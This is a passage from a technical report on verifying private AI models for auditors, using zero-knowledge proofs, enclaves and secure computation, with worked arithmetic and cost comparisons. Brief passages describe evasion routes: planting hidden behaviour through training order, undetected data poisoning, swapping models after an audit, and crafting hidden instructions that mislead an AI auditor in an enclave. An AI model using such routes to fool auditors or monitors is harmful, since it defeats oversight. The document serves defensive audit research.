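*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the guarantees such a proof needs. Completeness means an honest owner with a true statement can produce a proof that passes. Soundness means an owner with a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing, however it cheats. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the hidden part except that the statement is true.

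Soundness holds even if the owner doesn't follow the protocol, which is a large advantage over the semi-honest protocols used at InfoJobs and in Microsoft's tests. But zero knowledge covers only the proof, so the published score can still reveal private information, just as the InfoJobs totals could reveal a rejected applicant's gender.

### A small layer worked by hand

Proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a huge prime, so the owner first has to turn the model into equations between such numbers. Take a layer with two inputs, 1.3 and 2.0, and one output. Its hidden weights are 0.9 and −0.4, and it adds a hidden constant, 0.1. It then applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An ordinary computer would calculate

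1.3 × 0.9 + 2.0 × (−0.4) + 0.1 = 0.47

and ReLU would leave 0.47 as it is. To prove this, the owner goes through four steps:

1. It multiplies the inputs and weights by a scale factor, here 10, to get 13, 20, 9 and −4. The product of two scaled numbers is 100 times too large, so the constant has to become 10. The owner commits to the three hidden numbers, 9, −4 and 10.
2. It proves that the layer's numbers satisfy the equation 13 × 9 + 20 × (−4) + 10 = 47.
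3. The next layer expects numbers scaled by 10, so the owner divides 47 by 10 and rounds to 5. Ordinary division does not exist in this arithmetic, so it proves the result by multiplication instead.
4. It proves that ReLU turns 5 into 5. ReLU is not made of additions and multiplications, so a public table lists every possible input with its output, such as (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The owner shows that its pair is in the table without revealing which pair it is.

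The rounding rule in step 3 comes from Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, the paper that introduced ZkAudit. If b is a divided by c and rounded to the nearest whole number, then some remainder r satisfies

2a + c = 2c × b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

Here a is 47, c is 10 and b is 5, so 104 = 20 × 5 + 4. If the owner claimed that b was 4, the remainder r would be 24, and if it claimed 6, r would be −16. Both are outside the permitted range, so only 5 passes. The owner proves that r is in range with another table, which lists the permitted values.

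The layer's proved output, 5, stands for 0.5 instead of 0.47. A scale factor of 1,000 would give 470 and remove the error, but the tables would have to list many more values, so proving would take longer.

The auditor can't see the numbers, so it can't check the equations one by one. Instead, the owner encodes all the numbers as polynomials and commits to them, and the auditor checks the equations at random points, much as in the Arc system. In most current systems, these points come from a hash of the owner's commitments, so the owner can't choose them and no auditor has to be online while the owner makes the proof.

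### How ZkAudit works

ZkAudit has two stages. In the first, the owner proves how it trained the model:

1. It publishes a commitment to every training example, sorted in a fixed order.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which the model will see the examples. Otherwise, an owner could choose an order that plants hidden behaviour in the model.
3. The owner trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model. For each step, it proves that it calculated the model's output, the error and the change to the weights correctly.
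4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the second stage, someone sends the owner an audit function, a program that takes the training data and weights as input. The owner runs the program and publishes the output with a proof. This proof also hashes the weights, so the owner can't substitute a different model for the one it trained.

The data and weights stay hidden. The public sees the commitments, the audit function, its output, the proofs and the model's architecture, which has to be public because the equations depend on it.

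Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested the system on a small film recommender and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with up to 3.5 million parameters. They used a machine rented for $1.286 an hour.

| | Film recommender | MobileNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one training step on one example | 3 to 24 seconds | 48 to 328 seconds |
| Time to check the proof | 6 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
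| Size of the proof | 4.6 KB | 9 KB |
| Accuracy lost through whole-number arithmetic | None at sufficient precision | 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points |

The longer times are for higher precision, and each doubling of the scale factor roughly doubled the time. An earlier system had cut off the extra digits instead of rounding them. When the team did the same, the accuracy of three versions of MobileNet fell by 10 to 11 percentage points.

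### The cost of ZkAudit's example audits

| Audit | What the owner proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Where the recommender ranks a given film among all films | $0.42 to within 5 percentage points, $10.59 to within 1 |
| Copyright | No training image closely resembles the copyright holder's image | $108 for 1,020 images |
| Demographic disparity | Summary statistics on the groups represented in the data | $108 for 1,020 images |
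| Counterfactual | How the recommendations change if the owner trains the model again with different inputs or settings | $8,456 |

In the censorship audit, a user who suspects that a platform is hiding an item can compare the model's ranking with the item's actual position. Proving the rank of every item would cost too much, so the owner uses a random sample. The chance that a sample of N items misses the true rank by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For 600 items and a margin of 5 points, this is

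2 × e^(−2 × 600 × 0.05²) ≈ 10%

In the test, the error was only 1.1 points. A margin of 1 point requires 25 times as many items, which explains the higher price.

The cheapest audits cost so little partly because their prices exclude the proof of training. The counterfactual audit consists mainly of two proofs of training, so one such proof for the film recommender must cost about $4,200. Without that proof, a user would know that the $10.59 audit used the committed weights but not how the owner had produced them. The training costs are estimates, because the team trained the models in full but calculated the cost of the proofs instead of generating all of them.

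The paper compares the $8,456 with the $13 million that an S&P 500 company pays on average for a financial audit. This comparison favors ZkAudit, since a financial audit covers a whole company and this one covered a small film recommender. Training under secure computation is a better comparison. For one image model, the proofs would cost $2,417, whereas a semi-honest protocol would cost $475,234 in network traffic alone.

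Time is a greater obstacle than money. One of the test datasets has 15,557 photographs of skin diseases. At 328 seconds each, the proofs for a single pass through the data would take 59 days on one machine:

15,557 × 328 / 86,400 ≈ 59

The owner could spread the work across many machines, but language models train on far more data and have thousands of times as many parameters.

The image classifiers in these tests started from a public model, and the proof covers only the further training. If the public model had been trained on the copyrighted picture, the copyright audit would not reveal it. ZkAudit also doesn't detect poisoned data, which someone has altered to make the model misbehave.

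This was still an advance. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, earlier proofs of training had covered either much simpler models or neural networks without softmax, which classifiers normally use. Proofs of training are still mostly confined to research, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes recent work on them as prototypes.

### zkLLMPoT: testing the finished model

In zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues prove only how a finished language model performs on the auditor's text, so the computation required no longer depends on how long the model trained. The auditor chooses the measure and the acceptable range of results, and the owner commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the text only after that, so the owner can't tune the model to it.

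The usual measure is loss, which shows how badly the model predicts the next piece of text:

loss = −Σ log p(correct next token)

A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 1.39 if the model gave it 0.25. An auditor can check fairness by comparing the loss on two groups' texts. An unusually low loss on a single passage suggests that the model has memorised it. To check safety, the auditor can measure the probability the model gives to a suitable refusal.

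None of this requires the model to write an answer. A model could assign a fairly high probability to a refusal and still give dangerous instructions some of the time, so the safety measure is a weaker test than reading the model's answers, which is what AVERI did with Gemini. The owner also sees the auditor's text, so an auditor could use a private benchmark only once.

The speed comes largely from a method called sumcheck, which proves the sum of a long hidden table without going through its entries. Suppose the table holds 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the owner claims that they add up to 17. It commits to a formula that gives these four numbers when X and Y are 0 or 1:

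T(X, Y) = 3 − X + 2Y + 3XY

The owner adds T(X, 0) and T(X, 1) and sends the result, 8 + X. The auditor checks that its values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 8 and 9, add up to 17. The auditor then picks a random value for X, say 4, which makes 8 + X equal to 12. The owner next sends T(4, Y) = −1 + 14Y. Its values at Y = 0 and Y = 1 are −1 and 13, which add up to 12, so the auditor picks a random value for Y, say 3, and gets 41. The owner then uses the commitment to prove that T(4, 3) is 41.

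If the owner had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to start with a false formula, such as 8 + 2X. At X = 4 this gives 16 instead of 12, so the owner would have to keep lying until the check against the commitment failed. Each round removes one variable, so a table of 8 million numbers needs only 23 rounds. In a real proof, random masks also hide the formulas.

| | Models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 13 billion parameters |
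|---|---|---|
| Proving | 41 to 59 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Checking | Under half a second | Under half a second |
| Committing to the weights, once per model | 138 to 206 seconds | About half an hour |

These figures are for 512 tokens of text on one Nvidia A100 GPU. The half-hour figure is an estimate from the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters.

Liang and colleagues calculated each model's proving time by timing each kind of operation separately, on synthetic data of the right dimensions, and adding up the results, rather than by timing a complete proof. When they compared models of different sizes, they estimated some of these times from measurements at other sizes. Their breakdown covers matrix products, normalisation, activation functions and attention (which relates each token to the others), but has no separate time for looking up tokens or encoding their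 positions. Every audit also needs new commitments to the model's intermediate values, and they don't report how long these take.

A real audit would therefore take longer, though the missing work seems unlikely to increase the time from seconds to days. Longer texts would also take more time, because softmax already accounts for 56–64% of the proving time and works on a grid that quadruples when the text length doubles. The GPU was also reserved for the test, and the same work took up to 70 times as long when other users shared it.

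Liang and colleagues compare their times with the 328 seconds that ZkAudit needs for one training step of a much smaller model, but the two systems prove different things. A low loss on medical text shows that a model predicts medical text well, but a copyright holder who wants to know what was in the training data still needs a proof of training, or has to settle for signs of memorisation.

### NanoZK: a proof for every answer

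*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) addresses the risk that a provider could quietly switch to a cheaper model after an audit. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches a proof to each answer. NanoZK makes a separate proof for each layer and links them with a chain of hashes, so several machines can work at once. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 KB.

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. Wang measured complete layers only up to 128 numbers per token, where each layer took 94 seconds. At 256, the computer ran out of memory. For GPT-2 itself, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for the whole model, which 12 GPUs could reduce to about two minutes.

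This projection looks optimistic because it assumes that a GPU does the main calculation 15 to 30 times as fast as the processor in the tests. When Wang tried that calculation on a consumer GPU, it was at most about twice as fast as a processor running 32 threads. According to figures Wang collects, other systems have already proved GPT-2 computations in 16 to 22 seconds. Checking is also slow, and is projected to take six minutes at GPT-2's size, or 30 seconds on 12 threads.

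An auditor can save time by checking only some of the layers. If it picks 6 of the 12 at random for each answer, it has a 50% chance of catching a provider that tampered with one layer in one answer, and a 97% chance if the provider did so in five answers. The auditor must choose the layers after the provider has committed to its calculations, or the provider could tamper with a layer that won't be checked.

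NanoZK suits decisions that can wait a few minutes, such as a medical or legal assessment, and logs that an auditor checks later. Wang does not propose it for live conversation. NanoZK assumes that the model always picks its most likely next token, but most chatbots choose partly at random. To cover such chatbots, the provider would have to prove that it had not picked the random numbers to its own advantage.

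### The overhead of proving

Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues measured how much time a proof adds to one answer from a model in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025). Their framework, ZKMLOps, runs existing proof tools as steps in a company's usual process for developing and checking models. A simple model with 110 parameters took 4.7 microseconds to classify one person's income. Proving the answer took 390 or 594 milliseconds, depending on the tool, which is roughly 80,000 to 130,000 times as long. The ratio was similar for a small neural network.

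For comparison, Scaramuzza and colleagues cite older studies in which enclaves took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary computing. The ratio for proofs is acceptable when the model is small, because a bank can easily wait half a second for one audited decision, but it would rule out proving every answer from a large chatbot.

Five versions of MobileNet v2 all took about 7.8 seconds, even though they ranged from 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters. The team attributes this to the tool padding each one to the same size before proving it. But the largest version does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest, and each ran only once, so someone should repeat the test before relying on the result.

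A provider can reduce the cost by proving a random sample of its answers. With one proof per 1,000 answers, the average time for the 110-parameter model fell to 1.5 milliseconds. This would still catch a provider that swapped models often. If it used a cheaper model for 5% of 100,000 requests, the chance that at least one of those 5,000 answers fell into the sample would be

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

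The provider would have to commit to all its answers before it learned which ones to prove. A customer whose answer was not sampled would have no proof about it.

### Fairness, robustness and secret answers

A proof can also cover more cases than anyone could test. In Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, the owner proves that a classifier is locally robust, which means that no small change to a given input x₀ would change its answer:

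for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ < ε, the model puts x in the same class as x₀

Because there are too many possible changes to try them all, the proof tracks the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could reach. In the small layer above, suppose that each input may change by up to 0.1. The value before ReLU is then at least 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 2.1 + 0.1 = 0.34 and at most 0.9 × 1.4 − 0.4 × 1.9 + 0.1 = 0.60. If the same class always scores highest within the final layer's limits, the answer can't change.

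For curved functions, the owner has to search at length for two straight lines that enclose the curve. It does this outside the proof and proves only that the lines are valid, which takes four simple comparisons. Zhong and colleagues proved the robustness of a network with 2.9 million parameters in five minutes, and checking the proof took 10 seconds. But each proof covers only one input. A hospital could prove that a typing error would not change one patient's risk level, but it would need another proof for the next patient.

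*ZK-SR117* (2026) applies proofs to fair lending, proving the demographic parity gap on 32,768 real mortgage applications from 2022, split into 32 batches. Each batch took under four seconds, and the combined gap was within 0.0029 of the true figure. A random number determines which records enter each batch, so a bank can't pick favourable ones, but it could still commit to false records at the start.

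In *P4Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues use proofs to hide a benchmark's answers instead of a model's weights. They publish the problems and keep the answers private, and a model's provider proves that its answer is correct without revealing it. The proof takes little computation because it doesn't have to show how the model found the answer. But the method works only for problems whose answers a program can check, and the proof doesn't show which model solved the problem, or whether a model did.

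### What "trustless" leaves out

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call their audits trustless. The term is fair for the calculation, because nobody has to trust the owner, a cloud company or a chipmaker to run it correctly, or trust two organisations not to collude. Scaramuzza and colleagues are more careful, writing that proofs relocate trust instead of removing it. An audit can still go wrong in several ways.

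A large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problem that the commitments in ZkAudit, zkLLMPoT and NanoZK depend on, and anyone who had one could then forge proofs. Liang and colleagues' commitments would still keep the weights secret, because no amount of computing power can remove their random masks. Proofs based only on hash functions should resist quantum computers, but they are larger and take longer to check. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept the quantum risk for financial audits, which they expect to matter for only five to ten years.

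Some systems also need a setup ceremony. The version of ZkAudit that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested uses public parameters derived from a secret random number, and anyone who knew that number could forge proofs. More than 75 participants created the parameters together, each adding a secret. The setup is safe if at least one of them was honest and kept no copy of their secret. ZkAudit can also run without a ceremony, but its proofs are then larger. zkLLMPoT and NanoZK don't need a ceremony.

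A mistake in the equations would be harder to notice. If the programmer of the small layer had forgotten to check the range of the remainder, the owner could claim an output of 9, because 104 = 20 × 9 − 76 is a true equation. The proof would pass without any fault in the cryptography, because it would be proving the wrong statement. The auditor has to check the equations and tables or trust someone who has. Even correct equations describe the whole-number version of the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that this version can differ from the original by up to 0.1%, which could matter if a result is close to a legal limit.

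Proofs can't show that the data are genuine or well chosen either. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that the owner of a social media platform would also have to prove that the data came from the real database and that it had prepared them correctly.

Finally, the committed model may not be the one that customers use. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars ran differently during emissions tests than on the road. A proof for every answer would solve the problem, but at present this is practical only for small models or for customers who can wait. The owner of a larger model could serve it from an enclave that checks its hash, as in the Cambridge design, but customers would again have to trust the chip. Either way, customers need a reliable public list of commitments to know which one belongs to the model they are paying for.

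### Why the audit has to be a fixed function

The owner can only prove a calculation that someone has already turned into equations. The auditor therefore has to specify in advance what to measure, how to score it, how much data to use and which result counts as a pass. Demographic parity and accuracy on a multiple-choice test are easy to specify this way, but an instruction such as "find out whether this model is dangerous" is not.

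Much of METR's work at Anthropic could not be done through zero-knowledge proofs, because interviews and judgements can't be written as equations. An auditor who finds something strange can write a new function and ask for another proof, but each round takes time and the model's owner can refuse.

Open-ended tests of a model's behaviour fit slightly better. An auditor could question the model through its ordinary interface, using each answer to choose the next question, and ask for a proof only after finding a harmful answer. The proof would show that the committed model gave that answer, so the owner couldn't dismiss it as a fake. It wouldn't show how thoroughly the auditor had searched, and if the auditor found no harmful answers, there would be nothing to prove.

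People could judge the answers outside the proof, as in the Gemini test. If the audit function instead used a second model to score them, the owner would have to prove that model's calculations too.

### Use by regulators and auditors

None of these papers reports that a regulator or an independent auditor has relied on such a proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe their audits as proofs of concept. Scaramuzza and colleagues build their framework around an imagined audit of a bank's credit model and leave industry trials to future work. *ZK-SR117* matches nine elements of US guidance on banks' models to statements a bank could prove, but implements only the fairness measure and offers the rest as a design.

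Lending still looks like the most promising place to start. Many credit models are small enough to prove in seconds, the fairness measures are fixed formulas, and banks already have supervisors who can demand evidence. In the procedure that Scaramuzza and colleagues propose, the auditor needs more than the proof to issue a certificate, and must also establish where the input data came from, whether the proved statement matches the legal requirement, and whether the bank is using the same model for its customers.

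## The methods compared on a single audit

Suppose an auditor has 5,153 short prompts and wants to know how well a private language model of about 7 billion parameters answers them. Microsoft's 2024 test of Llama2-7B was almost exactly this audit, and the measurements by Rajore and colleagues show how long the audit takes on a trusted third party's machine, in an enclave and under secure computation. zkLLMPoT gives a rough guide for zero-knowledge proofs, at 131 seconds per text on a model with 13 billion parameters.

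### Machine time

Multiplying each time by the number of prompts gives the machine time for the whole audit:

Third party: 0.05298 × 5,153 ≈ 273 seconds, or 4.6 minutes

Enclave: 0.05354 × 5,153 ≈ 276 seconds, or 4.6 minutes

Secure computation: 12.269 × 5,153 ≈ 63,200 seconds, or 17.6 hours

Zero-knowledge proofs, one per prompt: 131 × 5,153 ≈ 675,000 seconds, or 188 hours

With vetted access or remote execution, the owner runs the model normally on its own machines, so the audit should take about as long as it would on the third party's machines.

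Under secure computation, the two parties also exchange 199 terabytes of data. Microsoft's machines had a 24 Gbit/s link, but over a 1 Gbit/s connection the transfer alone would take 18 days. The 17.6 hours probably also exclude the time to deliver the dealer's keys. Das and colleagues estimate 255 GB of keys per query, so the audit would need 1.3 petabytes of keys, which would take another 122 hours to send over Microsoft's link.

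Other proof systems give very different totals. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 388 seconds per proof on Llama-2-7B. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released in November 2026, is much faster. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, or a 1,024-token request every 9.3 seconds. Those figures are for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

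| Proof system | Model measured | Proving 5,153 prompts | Checking the proofs one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 556 hours | 3.4 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 188 hours | Under 43 minutes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 13 hours | 24 hours |

The 13-hour figure for FlashProve is for prompts that each fill a 1,024-token request. If the time fell in proportion to length, 100-token prompts would take 1.3 hours. The auditor could also check proofs in parallel. Checking one proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads but only 21 seconds on a single thread, so 24 threads that each checked a different proof might finish in about 75 minutes.

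FlashProve could not prove Llama2-7B itself because it requires a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026). Still, going by these figures, proofs no longer seem slower than secure computation.

These totals can be compared only by order of magnitude. Rajore and colleagues used H100 GPUs and samples of 100 tokens, while the zkLLMPoT figure is for an A100 GPU and 512 tokens. *DiFR* (2025) gives zkLLM's time on LLaMA-2-13B as 803 seconds, but *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) describes a test of that model with 2,048 tokens. Model size also matters. zkLLMPoT needed up to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model would probably take between 59 and 131 seconds, or 84 to 188 hours for the audit. However, zkLLMPoT's times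 leave out some operations.

The methods also differ in how well they protect the auditor. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner has to read the auditor's prompts to prove the answers, so the auditor could use them only once. An enclave or secure computation can hide the prompts from the owner.

### Staff time

The human work in an audit usually takes far longer than the computing. METR's study at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, or about 1,100 working hours, though it covered a much broader question than a score on 5,153 prompts. Running those prompts takes only 4.6 minutes of computing, but an auditor who visited a company just to run them would still have to negotiate a contract and learn the company's systems.

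The LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilots took almost 14 months from launch to finish. In both enclave trials, the main bottleneck was reaching agreement rather than computing.

Computing is also cheap. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request on a 32-billion-parameter model at 6.4 cents. Even if each of the 5,153 prompts cost that much, the total would be about $330, far less than the cost of 1,100 hours of expert work. Computing cost is therefore a weak reason to prefer one method to another for a single audit. It becomes important when an owner wants to give every customer evidence with every answer.

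### The five methods side by side

| Method | Who must be trusted | What a cheating owner could still do | What leaks | Cost | Which questions it can answer | Who can check the result afterwards | Largest real use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | The auditors, and the owner to show them complete records | Withhold records, redact evidence, drop a difficult auditor | Internal secrets, to the auditors | About 1,100 hours of staff time for METR's study | Almost any, including ones that arise during the work | Only people who can see the unredacted evidence | METR's study of Anthropic |
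| Remote execution | The owner | Reject questions, delete records, invent results | The auditor's code, to the owner; business facts in the results | Minutes of computing, months of preparation | Any program the owner approves | Nobody without the owner's help | 70 million rows of LinkedIn data |
| Enclave | The chipmaker, the host, and the authors of any code the auditor can't inspect | Serve customers another model; forge results if it can break the chip | The agreed results; everything inside if the chip fails | 4.6 minutes, plus code review | Any program both sides approve | Anyone who trusts the chip and can inspect the program | The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
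| Secure computation | The parties not to collude and, in most systems, to follow the protocol | Enter another model or false records | The model's architecture and the results | 17.6 hours and 199 terabytes, plus keys | Fixed calculations, preferably small ones | Usually only the participants | Boston's pay study; for AI, the InfoJobs trial with a simulated third party |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The designers of the proof system, and whoever checked its equations | Commit to false data; serve another model when it gives no proof | The architecture, and the prompts to the owner | 13 to 556 hours, depending on the system | Fixed calculations | Anyone, at any time | No known audit by a regulator; FlashProve's test on Llama 4 Maverick |

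The methods that can answer the widest range of questions leave outsiders with the least to check. METR could follow up a surprising document, but its readers mostly have to trust its account of what it found. Anyone can check a proof, but only for a question fixed beforehand. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend proofs for auditing individual decisions when someone may need to check the evidence months later. They prefer proofs on a sample for a fast, continuous stream of answers, and enclaves where the auditor is willing to trust the hardware.

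### Enclaves in place of proofs

In *Confidential Computing Proofs* (2024), Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues argued that an attested enclave can often replace a zero-knowledge proof. All six authors worked at Microsoft, which rents out enclaves, so they had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

Their example is a woman who wants to rent a sailboat. She has to convince its owner that she is at least 30, has a suitable licence and can pay, but she does not want to show him her documents. For an AI audit, the same procedure would work like this:

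1. The owner and the auditor agree on a program and a public claim, for example that the model with a certain hash scores at least 84% on a test.
2. The owner starts an enclave, and the chip measures the program and the claim.
3. The owner loads the weights.
4. The program checks the hash and runs the test. If the claim is true, the program requests an attestation from the chip. Otherwise it produces none.

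The attestation has the two main properties of a zero-knowledge proof. If the hardware works, nobody can obtain an attestation for a false claim. The attestation also reveals nothing about the weights beyond that claim, because the chip took its measurements before the weights arrived.

Enclaves can run existing software, with an overhead that Russinovich and colleagues put at under 10%. An attestation is between 640 bytes and about 2.4 KB, whereas one FlashProve proof is about 19 MB. A laptop can verify an attestation in less than 30 milliseconds. Several parties can each load their own secrets into an enclave. But to make a proof, one party has to see all the secret inputs, so proofs alone can't hide an auditor's prompts from the model's owner.

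The speed argument against zero-knowledge proofs has weakened since 2024, when the article described them as needing several orders of magnitude more computing power than the computation itself. FlashProve needs about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model, according to Help Net Security. Solberg's system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Both are still far slower than an enclave.

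A newer argument for enclaves is that they can run the same model customers use. FlashProve and Sable instead prove a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's developers compared 192 ordinary replies with their whole-number model's top choices, and no reply matched at every position, according to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An owner who wants the proof to apply to its product therefore has to serve customers the whole-number version. This may not make the product much worse. In Solberg's tests, two Qwen3 models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on school-style mathematics and general knowledge questions.

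### What happens when a chip or a proof fails

Someone who breaks an enclave's chip may be able to read everything inside as well as forge results. A flaw that makes a proof system unsound lets an owner claim a score of 84% for a model that scored 51%, but it need not expose any weights, because soundness and zero knowledge can fail independently.

How much this difference matters depends on where the enclave is. In the basic design of Russinovich and colleagues, the model owner making the claim runs the enclave on its own machine. If the chip's security fails there, the owner can read its own weights, which does no harm. But the owner also has the physical access that the 2025 attacks required and the strongest motive to forge a result. An independent host would make forgery by the owner harder, but a broken chip could then expose the weights to that host. With a proof, the owner can keep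 the weights on its own machines without gaining any ability to forge the result.

If the enclave also holds the auditor's prompts, either location puts someone's secrets at risk. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't solve this, because the owner has to see the prompts.

Proof systems can also leak information about the weights. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to generate a proof might reveal such information, and the current version has no protection against this. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a private model's weights. If every prompt had its own proof, this audit would produce more than a quarter of that number. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a much faster method that takes milliseconds per answer, but it is a poor choice for a private model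 because each proof contains some of the weights.

If overheating flips a bit during the calculation and nobody notices, an enclave may attest to a wrong result, whereas a proof would fail the auditor's check. Russinovich and colleagues suggest building repeated checks into the enclave's program and accepting only processors in data centres that the auditor trusts. Every method also requires people to read the code. FlashProve's developers proved the security of its protocol in the proof assistant Lean, but they do not promise that the program matches the protocol in every detail.

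Enclaves are therefore most convincing when an independent company hosts the machine and the audit's secrets aren't valuable enough to justify an expensive attack, and least convincing when the owner hosts it and has a lot to gain from a false result. They are also a doubtful choice for evidence that has to last, because someone who steals a signing key years later could produce backdated attestations. A public log of the genuine attestations, recorded at the time, would help expose the forgeries.

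### A commitment before a vetted audit

South argues for combining proofs, secure computation and enclaves in a single system. The simplest combination uses none of these and instead pairs vetted access with a commitment to the model's weights. The owner publishes the commitment before the auditors arrive. The auditors then check that the model they examine matches it, and cite it in their report.

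An ordinary hash of the weights ties the report to one particular model, but readers still have to trust the auditors' judgement. The hash also has limited use after the audit, because only someone with access to the weights can compare them with it. A commitment made for a proof system is more useful because customers can check proofs of individual answers. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to Llama 4 Maverick, and customers then check the proofs against a 6.5 MB file. One commitment is enough for roughly 16 million requests. If METR had examined the committed model, a customer with a valid proof would know that METR's findings applied to the model that answered them.

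The parts exist, but nobody has announced an audit that combines them. The published terms of METR's access to Anthropic mention no such commitment, and Ticong notes that Anthropic has not announced using FlashProve in its commercial Claude services.

An owner can also link an audited model to its service without generating a proof for every answer. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest running the service in an enclave, keeping a signed public log of every model the servers load, or linking all questions and answers in a chain of hashes. The log adds the least overhead, but it works only if the servers can't load a model without recording it.

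### An enclave run with proofs on a sample

An auditor worried about broken chips could run all 5,153 prompts in an enclave and demand proofs for some of the answers. The enclave would first commit to every answer. A public random number would then select 100 of them, and the enclave would prove that the committed model had produced those answers. If 5% of the answers were forged, the chance that the sample would include at least one is

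1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

At 131 seconds each, 100 proofs would take 3.6 hours instead of 188. At FlashProve's speed they would take about 16 minutes.

The enclave provides speed and hides the prompts from the owner. The proofs make forgery risky even for someone who has broken the chip, but a broken chip would still expose the prompts and possibly the weights. The proofs also have to be made inside the enclave, or the owner would see the 100 selected prompts. Russinovich and colleagues mention making proofs inside an enclave as extra protection for whoever makes them. The enclave would also have to run the whole-number version of the model, because honest answers from the ordinary version could look forged.

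Researchers have built parts of this design. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests proofs of randomly selected layers on GPT-2, on a 1.1-billion-parameter model and on Llama-2-70B, though it ran the largest model only once. Priveri combines sampling with secure computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that it hides test inputs with known answers among the real inputs. The machines can't distinguish the two, so any cheating risks detection. Priveri takes 22.1 seconds per token on Llama-2-7B, or about 32 hours for this audit if every answer is one token long. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) presents protocols that also use private computation to check a model's answers, through either secure computation or homomorphic encryption.

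An enclave also makes it easier to commit to the prompts. The auditor can publish a commitment to them and load them into the enclave, which checks that they match the commitment. Rajore and colleagues point out that the auditor then doesn't need a separate zero-knowledge proof that it used the right test.

### Noise on the results that leave an enclave

If the prompts come from real users' records, the program in the enclave can add noise for differential privacy before it releases a score. Neither side can then see the exact figure or remove the noise.

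For one overall score, the noise hardly matters. Suppose each of the 5,153 prompts comes from a different person. One person can then change the percentage of correct answers by at most 1/5,153. With ε = 0.1, the scale of the noise is

(1 / 5,153) / 0.1 ≈ 0.0019, or 0.19 percentage points

The noise will stay below about 0.6 points 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling error on a test of this size can be as large as 1.4 points. But if the auditor wants a separate score for a group of 50 people, the noise scale rises to 20 points and the result is useless.

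An enclave that erases everything when it shuts down also erases the record of how much of the privacy budget the auditor has spent, so a restart would reset the budget. The parties therefore have to keep the running total somewhere neither can change it, such as a public log.

OpenMined has used both parts of this combination, but separately: neither the GPT-2 trial nor the Gemini test reported adding noise to its results.

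### An AI auditor inside an enclave

The methods that rely least on people work poorly for questions that need judgement. Putting a language model in the enclave as the auditor might remedy this. Both sides approve a written plan that lists the data each will supply, the instructions the model will follow and the results the enclave may release. They then load their data, and the enclave runs only that plan.

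Such an auditor could compare the public and private versions of a company's risk report and say whether the public one is misleading, without showing the private version to any outsider. An ordinary program could limit leaks by restricting each result to "yes" or "no". A weekly check would then release at most 52 bits a year, whatever the model had read.

The two sides also have to trust the model's judgement. If it is an open model that both can inspect, the owner can practise on an identical copy until it finds hidden instructions that mislead the model. The plan could reduce this risk by allowing several models and having the enclave pick one at random. It could also let the owner appeal against a mistaken finding by submitting more evidence to the enclave. But the model can judge only the documents it receives. Human auditors would still have to visit the company to find out which documents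 matter, choose the questions and make sure the enclave stays connected to the company's real records.

Developers have built a prototype that runs an open model in an enclave and completes example plans from start to finish. In one plan, a company is allowed to learn only what share of a user's conversations are about work. The public demonstration isn't secure, since anyone can sign in as either party, and it hasn't been tested against someone determined to cheat.
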